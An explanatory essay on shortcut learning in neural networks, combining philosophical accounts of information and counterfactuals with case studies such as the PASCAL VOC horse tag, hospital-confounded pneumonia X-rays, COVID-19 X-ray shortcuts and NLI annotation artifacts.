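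On these pictures, the ground is therefore the better predictor of the label. The two units give different answers on 280 of the 2,000 pictures, and A is right on about 190 of those and B on about 90, so the most accurate way to combine them is to follow A every time and ignore B. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes the same tendency in real networks, which are more likely to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. The survey adds that very large networks may memorise the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Here, a network that memorised those 100 pictures would have a perfect training score but would still have learned very little about the shape of a cow.

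We can then test both units on 2,000 new pictures in which the animal and the ground are independent, with 500 of each combination. Unit A still fires for grass, but half of the animals on grass are now camels, so it carries 0 bits about the animal, while Unit B still carries 0.53 bits.

Bits can also mislead, because they don't show which animal A's firing indicates. If 950 of the 1,000 cows stood on sand and 950 of the camels on grass, A would again carry 0.71 bits, because its failure to fire would now be a good sign of a cow. A network that still treated A's firing as a sign of a cow would be right 5% of the time. Dretske complained that such averages measure how much information there is but not what it is. He remarked that there is no meaningful average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

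By Dretske's 1981 definition, the strictest standard, neither unit is a sign of a cow, because the probability of a cow is only 0.95 when A fires and 0.9 when B does. Unit A does count as a sign of grass, because grass is certain to be there when A fires. Since the definition rejects both units as signs of a cow, it can't explain why we should prefer B. To explain that, we have to know why cows and grass go together and what happens when they don't.

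### Where the correlation between target and cue comes from

A target and a cue can be correlated because of chance in a finite sample, how the data were collected, a shared cause in the world, or the make-up of the object.

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with animals and appears in half of all photographs. It has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the labels perfectly in a set of ten pictures, but a network can use many thousands of features, so several may match. With 2,000 pictures, a perfect match by chance is effectively impossible. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) applies a more general test to pairs of sentences, where a program has to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. If a feature is unrelated to the labels, each label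 should be equally common among the examples with that feature. The z-statistic measures the departure from this even split in standard deviations.

For grass in the invented collection, the departure is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. The standard deviation for 1,000 pictures is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016, so z is about 28. Even with ten thousand features to check, a value above 5 would be hard to attribute to chance. But the outline that unit B detects has a z of about 25, which makes it nearly as suspicious as grass by this measure. The statistic can't show which link is accidental, so someone has to judge that. The paper does this by choosing in advance features that should not give the label away, such as sentence length or the number of words the two sentences share.

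The way people collect data can produce the correlation even if it doesn't exist in the world. Suppose photographers send a picture library 1,000 pictures each of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. The editor thinks that cows belong on grass and camels on sand, so she accepts 950 pictures of each of those combinations and 50 of each of the other two. The result is the collection described above. In the philosopher David Papineau's terms, two quantities are causally linked if one causes the other or if they have a common cause, but not if they merely have a common effect. Here the animal and the ground have only a common effect, the editor's decision.

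A shared cause can produce the same numbers. Suppose half the pictures come from a wet region, where 97.4% of the animals are cows, 97.4% of the ground is grass, and the animal and the ground are independent. Its 1,000 pictures show 949 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 25 camels on grass and 1 camel on sand. The other half come from a dry region with the proportions reversed, and the two regions together again give 950 and 50. The climate is the common cause, and in Papineau's terms it *screens off* the correlation, which means that the correlation disappears once we take the climate into account. Within the wet region, an animal is about 97% likely to be a cow on either ground, so unit A adds no information about the animal once we know the region. In reality, cows also affect where they stand, since farmers lead them to pasture.

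A table of animals and grounds cannot show whether the climate or the editor produced the correlation, but the cause affects how well the network will work on new pictures. Suppose the developers release the network to people who photograph animals in the places the original pictures came from. If the climate produced the correlation, a rule based on grass will still be right 95% of the time. If the editor produced it by rejecting pictures of cows on sand, the rule's accuracy will fall to 50%, because nobody filters the users' pictures.

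The outline of a cow is different, because it comes from the make-up of the animal. It can mislead in some pictures, such as when a camel faces the camera and its hump is hidden, but neither an editor nor a change of climate can change the shape of cows. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes a similar distinction for words. In a collection of restaurant reviews, "pizza" and "amazing" may both go with praise, but it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" to complain. Eisenstein explains that how often things occur together tends to change from one setting to another, while the basic facts of a language, such as what its words mean, are generally stable.

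Some cues are hard to classify because they partly determine the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features by their probability of necessity, which is the probability that, when a feature and a label occur together, the label would have been different without the feature. For grass and cows this is zero, because a cow is still a cow without the grass. For "not" in "the food was not good" it is high, because removing the word makes the review favourable. The paper argues that features like "not" are the more common kind in language tasks. A model will make mistakes if it either relies on "not" alone or ignores it.

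### Swapping the animal and swapping the ground

A researcher who doesn't know where a correlation came from can still break it on purpose. Start with a picture of a cow on grass, for which both units fire. The researcher can replace the cow with a camel and keep the grass, which tests this counterfactual:

If the animal had not been a cow, and the ground had stayed the same, the unit would not have fired.

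Unit A goes on firing, so the counterfactual is false of it. Unit B falls silent for nine camels out of ten.

The researcher can also keep the cow and replace the grass with sand. This tests a different counterfactual:

If the ground had not been grass, and the animal had stayed the same, the unit would still have fired.

Unit A now falls silent. Unit B still fires for nine cows out of ten.

To test whether a unit detects cows, researchers need to change the animal and the ground separately. A unit that fires only for a cow on grass passes the first test, since it is silent for a camel in the same field, but fails the second because it stops firing when the cow is on different ground. A unit that fires for every picture passes the second test even though it doesn't distinguish cows from other animals.

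Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the idea behind the ground swap into a general definition. They had in mind stress tests such as changing the gender of the subject of a sentence, to see whether a program changes its estimate of the writer's mood. Let X be the input, let Z be the thing that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A predictor *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

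*f*(X(z)) = *f*(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

In the cow and camel pictures, Z is the ground, and the definition requires the output for each animal to stay the same when only the ground changes. A predictor that always gives the same answer meets the definition, because the output does not have to be correct.

Ordinary pictures can rule out that a predictor is counterfactually invariant, but they cannot confirm it. Veitch and colleagues show that when the label helps to produce the input, as the animal in a photograph helps to produce the pixels, an invariant predictor must be statistically independent of Z among examples with the same label. Unit A fails this test on unedited pictures because it fires for every cow on grass and no cow on sand. Unit B passes because it fires for 90% of cows on each, but it may still not be invariant. If we moved 1,000 cows from grass to sand, B could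 stop firing for 100 of them and start firing for 100 others, and the rate would still be 90%. To detect such changes, a researcher has to change the ground under individual cows.

Eisenstein constructs a small artificial language that has both correlation without dependence and dependence without correlation. Its sentences name a dish and then judge it, as in "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious". A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly praise goes with pizza and complaints with sushi. If α is 0.9, 95% of the sentences about pizza are favourable, the same as the proportion of cows on grass. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes whether a sentence is favourable, because that depends only on the rest of the sentence.

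Conversely, a balanced collection can hide a real dependence, because a feature that carries no information on its own may still matter a great deal. Suppose half of the favourable sentences have the form "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half of the unfavourable ones have the form "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". The word "delicious" and the negation then each carry 0 bits about the verdict, but changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can usefully define spuriousness without knowledge of the subject, and the cow and camel pictures support this. Researchers choose to swap the ground because they already know that ground does not make an animal a cow.

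### The available tests and their errors

People who evaluate a network work with new photographs, edited photographs or new training runs, because few of them can replace a real cow with a camel. The table gives the expected accuracy of two rules on the invented pictures. One rule labels an animal "cow" whenever unit A fires, and the other does so whenever unit B fires.

| Test pictures | Following A (grass) | Following B (outline) |
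|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the same source | 95% | 90% |
| A new source in which 70% of animals are on their usual ground | 70% | 90%, if nothing else differs |
| All grounds replaced with plain grey | 50% | 90% |
| Every cow on sand and every camel on grass | 0% | 90% |

The held-out test leaves the correlation intact, so it ranks the two rules in the wrong order. It is useful here for little more than ruling out chance.

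Pictures from a new source are real and resemble what the network will meet in use, but a new source seldom differs in only one respect. Cows photographed on beaches may also be of another breed, further from the camera and in harsher light, so a lower score does not show that the change of ground caused the drop. A steady score may only mean that the new source has the same correlation. Each test also exposes only the rules whose cues it changes. In the stars and moons experiment, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, test pictures with objects of random size would make a rule that counted white pixels fail. But a rule based on position would still work if the stars and moons stayed in their usual corners.

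Removing or inserting a cue can isolate it much better. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, trained a network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. They added a small white patch to one corner of every even digit, so they knew where the correlation came from. The network did well on the training images, but its error on images without the patch was much higher than that of a network trained without patches. A map of the pixels that most affected its answers showed that it relied mainly on the patch.

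They also tracked how much information the network's representation kept about the input. With the patches, this amount rose early in training and then dropped sharply, and the error on clean images grew from about the same point. They argue that a network that has found the patch can discard nearly everything else in the image. This measure may give an early warning of a shortcut, but they could calculate it only for an idealised network of infinite width, and even then only as an upper bound. It also reflects only how much information the network keeps about the image, so a low value would not show whether the remaining cue had a lawful connection with the target.

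Editing a picture can introduce errors. A cow cut out and pasted onto sand may have a faint halo, a shadow that falls the wrong way, or a few blades of grass left around its hooves, and the network may respond to any of these. One precaution is to paste some cows onto a different patch of grass as well. If the score falls as much for them as for the cows on sand, the editing is probably the cause. Replacing the grass with plain grey creates another problem, because the network has never seen such a background and may fail because the picture is strange, even if it doesn't need the grass. Greying out an equally large area that should not matter, such as the sky, gives a rough estimate of how much the strangeness alone lowers the score.

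An edit can also change more than the researcher intended. Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, since every change of colour also changed the smell. Their apparent skill disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell.

In a cue-conflict test, two cues point to different answers. For example, Geirhos and colleagues use a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label an elephant. Such a test shows which cue determines the label, but it can make the other cue look irrelevant. Suppose a network combined units A and B in the best way for the training pictures. It would follow A in every conflict and score 0% on the last line of the table, just like a network with no unit B. But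 B would still affect its confidence, which should be about 99% when the units agree and 68% when they don't. Anyone who runs a conflict test should therefore look at the scores for each label as well as the label the network chooses.

Finally, researchers can break the correlation in the training data and train a new network. This shows whether a network can do the task without the cue, but not whether the original network did. The simplest way to balance the cow and camel collection is to discard pictures until the four combinations are equally common, but that would leave only 50 of each, or 200 of the 2,000 pictures. If most of the 50 cows on sand came from one beach, the sea would be a new shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* discusses work by Schwartz and Stanovsky, who warned of this problem in language data, where evening out the labels for one feature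 may skew them for others.

Partial repairs may not be enough either. Adnan and colleagues also varied the share of even digits that had the patch during training, from 50% to 100%. When 80% or 90% had it, the networks recovered some of their ability to classify clean images. They suspected, but did not prove, that once a network has found the shortcut, it never fully regains its ability to find a better rule.

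### What would have been different if this had not been a cow?

The animal swap assumes that the ground would have stayed the same. One can object, as with the star that might have been a moon, that the ground would have changed too. If the animal in a picture of a cow on grass had not been a cow, it would have been a camel, and camels in this collection usually stand on sand. The picture would then probably have shown sand, and unit A would have been inactive. On this reasoning, A passes the counterfactual test, and the shortcut carries the information that there is a cow.

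Philosophers call such reasoning *backtracking*. It goes back from the supposed change to what would have had to differ beforehand, such as the climate, and then forward to other effects, such as the ground. The usual way to prevent it is to hold fixed everything that does not causally depend on the thing changed. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) discusses such a reading for counterfactuals about a person's choice. This reading of the picture puts a camel on the same grass, where unit A still fires and so fails the test. An editing program does much the same.

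Banning backtracking altogether, though convenient, would exclude a case that Dretske treats as a model of information, the barometer. Low air pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings the storm. Papineau (1978) discusses the barometer as a problem for theories that define causes through regularities, because under the right conditions a storm regularly follows a falling barometer. The counterfactual "if there had been no storm on the way, the barometer would not have fallen" is true only if we reason back from the missing storm to higher pressure, and forward from there to the reading. If we hold the pressure fixed and remove only the storm, the barometer still falls, so it would then carry no information about the storm.

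So if we allow backtracking, grass can give a network information about cows, but if we ban it, barometers cannot give us information about storms. Dretske does not pose this dilemma himself. It is an inference from his example and the usual rules for counterfactuals. The xerox principle does not resolve it. The reading carries information about the pressure without any backtracking, but linking the pressure to the storm requires a backtracking counterfactual, "if there had been no storm on the way, the pressure would not have been low." The same is true of any signal about the future, because the future does not cause the signal.

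Many writers on counterfactuals would not accept a ban on backtracking. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* treats backtracking and non-backtracking readings as suited to different tasks, and says backtracking is important in diagnosis, where one reasons from a symptom to what must have happened earlier. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals Revisited*, Khoo proposes that a counterfactual concerns the ways history could have gone from a past time set by the context. In the cow example, if we go back to when the photo was taken, the grass is already there. If we go back to the morning, when the farmer was choosing a field, a farmer with camels might have taken them to the sand. Even a strictly causal reading then lets the ground change, because the choice of field depends on the animal.

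Danilo Dantas proposes that backtracking is reasonable when the supposed state of affairs transmits less information about a past event than the actual one does. In the example with two regions, a camel is as good a sign of the climate as a cow, so this criterion does not permit the step from "a camel" to "a dry region". But if "not a cow" could also mean a horse, a goat or an empty field, it is a weaker sign of the climate than a cow is, and backtracking becomes reasonable. Whether backtracking is reasonable therefore depends on which alternatives one considers, and the picture alone doesn't determine those.

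Dretske's own theory suggests a better answer, which is to examine the underlying lawful regularity, because he calls counterfactual support a symptom of it. Backtracking from a missing storm to higher pressure follows the physics of the atmosphere. Backtracking from a camel to sand may follow the climate and the habits of farmers, or only an editor's taste. One could allow backtracking only when the connections it follows are stable. The barometer would then pass, the editor's collection would fail, and a link that depends on climate would fall somewhere in between.

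The barometer can also mislead, because its reading falls when someone carries it up a mountain, even if no storm is coming. Similarly, unit A stays inactive when a cow is on a beach. A sensible user corrects for the altitude, but a network that has learned only about grass has no other information to correct the error with.

The dispute doesn't affect unit B, which mostly responds to the animal whether or not the ground changes. It matters only for a unit like A, which passes when the ground may change with the animal and fails when it may not. Anyone who says that such a unit carries information about cows should say which condition they assumed and what connection is supposed to keep cows on grass where people will use the network.

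## Cues left by the way data were collected

The picture editor who rejected cows on sand was invented, but people who build real data sets make similar choices, usually without noticing. In several well-documented cases, a model learned to use a cue that got into the data because of who supplied the pictures, which scanner took them or what instructions the writers received.

### The tag on the horse pictures

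PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare programs for recognising 20 kinds of object, including horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two such programs. One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other, which relied on a tag, was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It measures small patches of a picture, compares them with a set of typical patches and adds up the weighted results. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which is 100% when a program ranks every picture with a horse above every picture without one, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

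To find out which pixels produced these scores, the researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the program's output for "horse" and passes it back through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. If *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, and *R*ⱼ is the share that unit *j* received, then the share of unit *i* is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ ( *z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ ) × *R*ⱼ.

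The pixels' shares add up to the original output, and a heatmap displays them as colours. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had already tested such maps on Fisher vector classifiers. Scrambling the regions of a picture in order of relevance lowered the score faster than scrambling them in random order, so the maps do pick out regions that affect the score.

The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, and all the tagged pictures came from the same online repository of horse photographs. The dataset had been a standard benchmark for almost a decade before anyone noticed the tags.

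A heatmap is only a clue to what an output depends on, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited some pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The classifier had correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, but it labelled the picture a horse after they pasted the tag into the corner.

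The classifier must have used other cues besides the tag, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, and the tag alone could not have produced a score of 80%. To find these cues, the researchers shrank the heatmaps to 20 by 20 squares, linked each one to those most like it, and looked for groups with few links between them. They found four groups. In one, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another, to the hurdles and other equipment of show jumping. The other two were both due to the tag, which appears in a different place in upright pictures than in wide ones.

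The hurdles also show why it is risky to infer a cue from scores alone. Both programs found horses more often in pictures with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles to do so. The network responded to the horse itself and to the rider's knees. Many of the horses in these pictures were facing the camera in mid-jump, and the network was very good at recognising horses in that pose.

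The network had also learned a shortcut from the way its developers prepared the pictures. The researchers missed it when they inspected the network's heatmaps by eye and found it only by grouping them. The network accepted only square pictures, so its developers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the edges. In pictures of aeroplanes this usually produced smooth bands of blue, and the network learned to use these bands as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the space with random noise instead lowered its "aeroplane" score more than any other method the researchers tried, while plain sky-blue lowered it least. The bands were not the network's main cue for aeroplanes.

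### Whether the tag carries information about horses

The match between tags and horses has an explanation, unlike the match between Dretske's two telephones. One website supplied many of the horse pictures and put its tag on them, so we can expect the same of other pictures from that site. But nothing about horses produces the tag, and a website for camel pictures would tag its pictures too.

Suppose that every tagged picture in the benchmark shows a horse, so the probability of a horse given the tag is 1 within the benchmark. Under Dretske's 1981 definition, the tag still does not carry the information that there is a horse, because no law guarantees that a tagged picture shows one. Under his 1988 account, the tag does indicate a horse, in the benchmark and in other pictures from the site, as long as the site tags only pictures of horses.

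On Cohen and Meskin's counterfactual theory, whether the tag carries information about the horse again depends on what we hold fixed. A website for horse pictures would not have published a photograph of a car, so on one reading the photograph would have had no tag if it had shown a car, and the tag carries information about the horse. But if we replace the horse with a car in the finished picture, the tag remains, so on this reading it carries no information about the horse. This second reading is the one to use for predicting what the classifier will do with a tagged picture of a car.

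The tag also carries information about horses by Shea's standard, since it makes a horse more likely and does so for a single reason throughout the pictures from that site. Millikan's version is harder to apply, because a website's habit of tagging its pictures is hardly a case of natural necessity. On Shea's account, the information the tag carries depends on the region. People's own holiday photographs have no tags, so the classifier must rely on riders and hurdles there. In a collection where a car magazine put a similar tag in the same corner, the tag could be a sign of cars.

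By Scarantino's measure, the tag carries information about horses whatever the reason the two occur together. If 5% of the pictures show horses and a fifth of those have the tag, the tag raises the probability of a horse from 5% to 100%, a gain of about 4.3 bits. But only one picture in a hundred has the tag, and its absence lowers the probability only to about 4%. On average the tag supplies about 0.045 bits per picture, roughly a sixth of what a perfect horse detector would supply. A cue can therefore be decisive wherever it appears and still account for little of a program's overall success.

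### Pneumonia and the hospital

In medicine, the source of an image can be a much more useful cue than the tag was. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept a smaller set from Indiana for testing. The three sets contained 158,323 X-rays in total. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

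The researchers measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. It did better on the mixture because it could also use the difference between the hospitals. A rule that ignored the patient's lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have scored 0.861. On the Indiana X-rays, where this difference didn't help, the network scored 0.815.

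Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. The researchers found the token's influence in this network, not in the one that detected pneumonia. When they divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, about 36 of these on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering up the token would not have removed the shortcut.

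The most persuasive experiment directly changed the link between hospital and disease. The researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group. The groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each group and tested it first on new X-rays from a group with the same division, then on X-rays from Indiana.

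| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Score on the same two hospitals | Score on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals differed, the better the networks did on those hospitals, whichever had the higher rate. When the rates were equal, the hospital gave no information about the disease, and the advantage on the training hospitals almost vanished. The scores for Indiana are less certain because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences between them are weak evidence. The rise in the other column is far too large to be chance.

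The original difference between the hospitals had at least two causes. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. This link between portable scanners and illness probably exists in many hospitals. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, and this second cause exists only in the data set. Anyone who applies Shea's standard here has to separate the two causes, because signs of a portable scanner might remain useful in a new hospital, but signs of generous labelling would not.

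Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. Another network identified whether X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 X-rays. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was recorded in 41.1% of the X-rays from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department.

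Zech and colleagues also mention a cue that might work everywhere and still be useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and drains often appear in the NIH data's X-rays of collapsed lungs, so a network could learn to detect the drain. The disease causes this cue through the doctor's decision to treat it, so the drain carries information about a collapsed lung by all but the strictest standards. But the drain appears only after a doctor has made the diagnosis, and the patients who most need the network's help don't have one. A medical tool therefore needs cues that are both lawfully connected to the disease and present before diagnosis.

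### COVID-19 and the shape of a letter

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this method. Their first data set combined 408 positive X-rays, gathered by other researchers from scientific articles and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources, however trivial, therefore separated the positive X-rays from the negative ones perfectly. Their second data set also drew positive and negative cases from separate collections, though it seemed safer because all its X-rays came from the region of Valencia in Spain.

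The networks did well on new X-rays from the data set they were trained on. Those trained on the first set lost half their predictive performance on the second, and those trained on the second also did badly on the first. Simpler models showed a similar drop. The researchers considered whether "positive" meant different things in the two sets, because published X-rays tend to show obvious disease while many people with a positive test have clear lungs. The drop remained when they counted only cases where a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

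Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some X-rays, but also arrows, image edges and the letters that mark left and right. To test the letters, the researchers swapped them between one positive and one negative X-ray. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative X-ray and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative X-ray's odds more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive X-ray's odds more. In another test, the researchers moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where shoulders tended to appear in positive X-rays, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These results are for individual pictures, but they show that the network depended on features no radiologist would accept as evidence of COVID-19.

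The networks may also have learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate program to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. It changed the letters and the edges, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. The X-rays therefore contained real signs of COVID-19 alongside the shortcuts, but the researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from the real signs.

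Testing a network at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. In both data sets, networks could identify a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from the front or the back. If men are more often positive for COVID-19 in both places, a network can improve its predictions in both by recognising men. By Shea's standard, a patient's sex might then count as information about COVID-19, provided the correlation has the same explanation in both places, but it is not evidence of disease in that patient's lungs.

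Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports the researchers' advice that each hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. If the proportions are similar across hospitals, this breaks the link between source and disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a data set before training on it. The "detectives" are models that each test for one kind of shortcut, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate positive from negative X-rays, the data contain that shortcut. This method detected both kinds in COVIDx, a popular collection that computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, a clean result covers only the properties that the detectives test, and a network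 might use others.

### Words that give away the answer

Data collection can leave cues in text as well as in pictures. To build large collections for natural language inference, the task of judging how two sentences are related, researchers showed paid workers one sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three hypotheses: one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right for 67.0% of the test pairs in one collection, SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34.3%. In MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it was right for about 53%.

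This was possible because workers had found quick ways to write the sentences. To contradict a premise, they often added "no", "nobody" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a sentence that followed from the premise, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write one that was merely possible, they added a purpose or a reason, which made the sentence longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. They gave the example of a premise about two dogs running through a field, followed by a hypothesis that mentioned animals outdoors, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs that a hypothesis followed from its premise.

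A classifier that never receives the premise cannot depend on how the two sentences are related, so its output stays the same if we change only the premise, even when the right answer changes. It still gets information about the label, through an unusually direct connection. The worker knew the label before writing the hypothesis, so the label helped to cause the wording. If the instruction had been to write something that followed from the premise, the worker would probably not have used the word "nobody". This counterfactual is true without backtracking, and on Cohen and Meskin's theory that is enough for the wording to carry information about what the worker was asked to do. People don't write the sentences in newspapers or contracts to instructions like these, so the connection doesn't exist there.

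Full models, which saw both sentences, may have used these cues too. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their simple classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs in SNLI and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers took the gap as a sign that the models relied heavily on the wording. This is plausible, but the hard pairs may also have been harder for other reasons, such as unusual phrasing, so the comparison is weaker evidence than editing the wording would provide.

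They also doubted that deleting the easy examples would help, since this too can create new shortcuts. If the contradictions that contain "no" were deleted, for example, the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested a different rule, one that uses both sentences. Under this rule, the hypothesis follows from the premise if all its words occur there. In MultiNLI's training data, the rule gave the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261, so it was correct about 89% of the time it applied. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation without giving up the first.

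McCoy and colleagues tested whether models followed the rule with HANS, a set of 30,000 new pairs generated from templates. In every pair the hypothesis used only words from the premise, but it followed from the premise in only half of them, so word overlap carried no information about the answer. For example, "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer saw the doctor. Four models that had done well on MultiNLI almost always answered that the hypothesis followed, so their scores were nearly perfect when it did and mostly below 10% when it did not. BERT, the strongest of them, was wrong on every pair that exchanged subject and object. A model that guessed at random would have scored about 50%, so scores near zero are good evidence that the models were applying something like the rule.

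People also found the test harder than ordinary examples, and paid workers averaged 76%. But they did about equally well on both kinds of pair, 75% when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it did not, so they were probably not using the same rule.

The researchers then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, and retrained the models. Most now did very well on HANS. BERT's score on the ordinary test barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so its success there had not required the shortcut. But when the researchers left some types of sentence out of the additional data, BERT handled some of them correctly and failed completely on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis. The additional data had included many passive sentences that did not entail it, so BERT may have learned a new shortcut about passives.

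### Models without labels, and text written by models

The results on HANS date from 2019 and describe models much weaker than today's, so they don't show how a current language model would score. The cues, however, still appear in newer data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports on three datasets in which large language models, instead of paid workers, wrote the hypotheses. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses again did far too well. Those trained on one language model's hypotheses worked better on other language models' hypotheses than on people's, which suggests that language models share writing patterns of their own. The cues presumably persisted because the language models, like the paid workers, received the label first and then had to write a sentence to fit it.

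Researchers still use the old datasets, which contain the old cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words that a hypothesis-only model most associates with contradiction in SNLI. Its remedy gives less weight during training to examples that such a model can solve. Leaving out this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points. That figure is weak evidence of whether the remedy works, because the SNLI test set contains the same cues, so a model that stopped using them might well lose accuracy.

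Many current systems begin with a model that learned without labels for the task at hand, and these models can also rely on shortcuts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied PubMedCLIP, a medical model of this kind that learned to match pictures with the text that accompanies them. They used its internal representation of X-rays to train a COVID-19 classifier, again with many negative cases from the NIH and a smaller mixed collection from the web. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It made no mistakes on the NIH X-rays, but it falsely reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases from the web collection. When the researchers examined why PubMedCLIP represented two positive X-rays as similar, they found that it was responding to writing on both images.

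The original CLIP model had the same tendency with photographs of trucks. It treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP identified eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers put a logo on every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the truck itself in the same pair of pictures. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore attribute the problem more to the training method than to the data. Writing in a picture often helps to match the picture with its caption, so CLIP's training encourages the model to represent writing.

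Here the model became sensitive to the cue before the cue was correlated with the task. CLIP's activations depended on writing before anyone used it on trucks or COVID-19, and the correlation came later, with the data for the new task. The same sensitivity to writing would be useful in a program that reads road signs. A developer who adopts such a model therefore has to examine both the history of the model, which determines the cues it responds to, and the history of the new data, which determines what those cues are correlated with.

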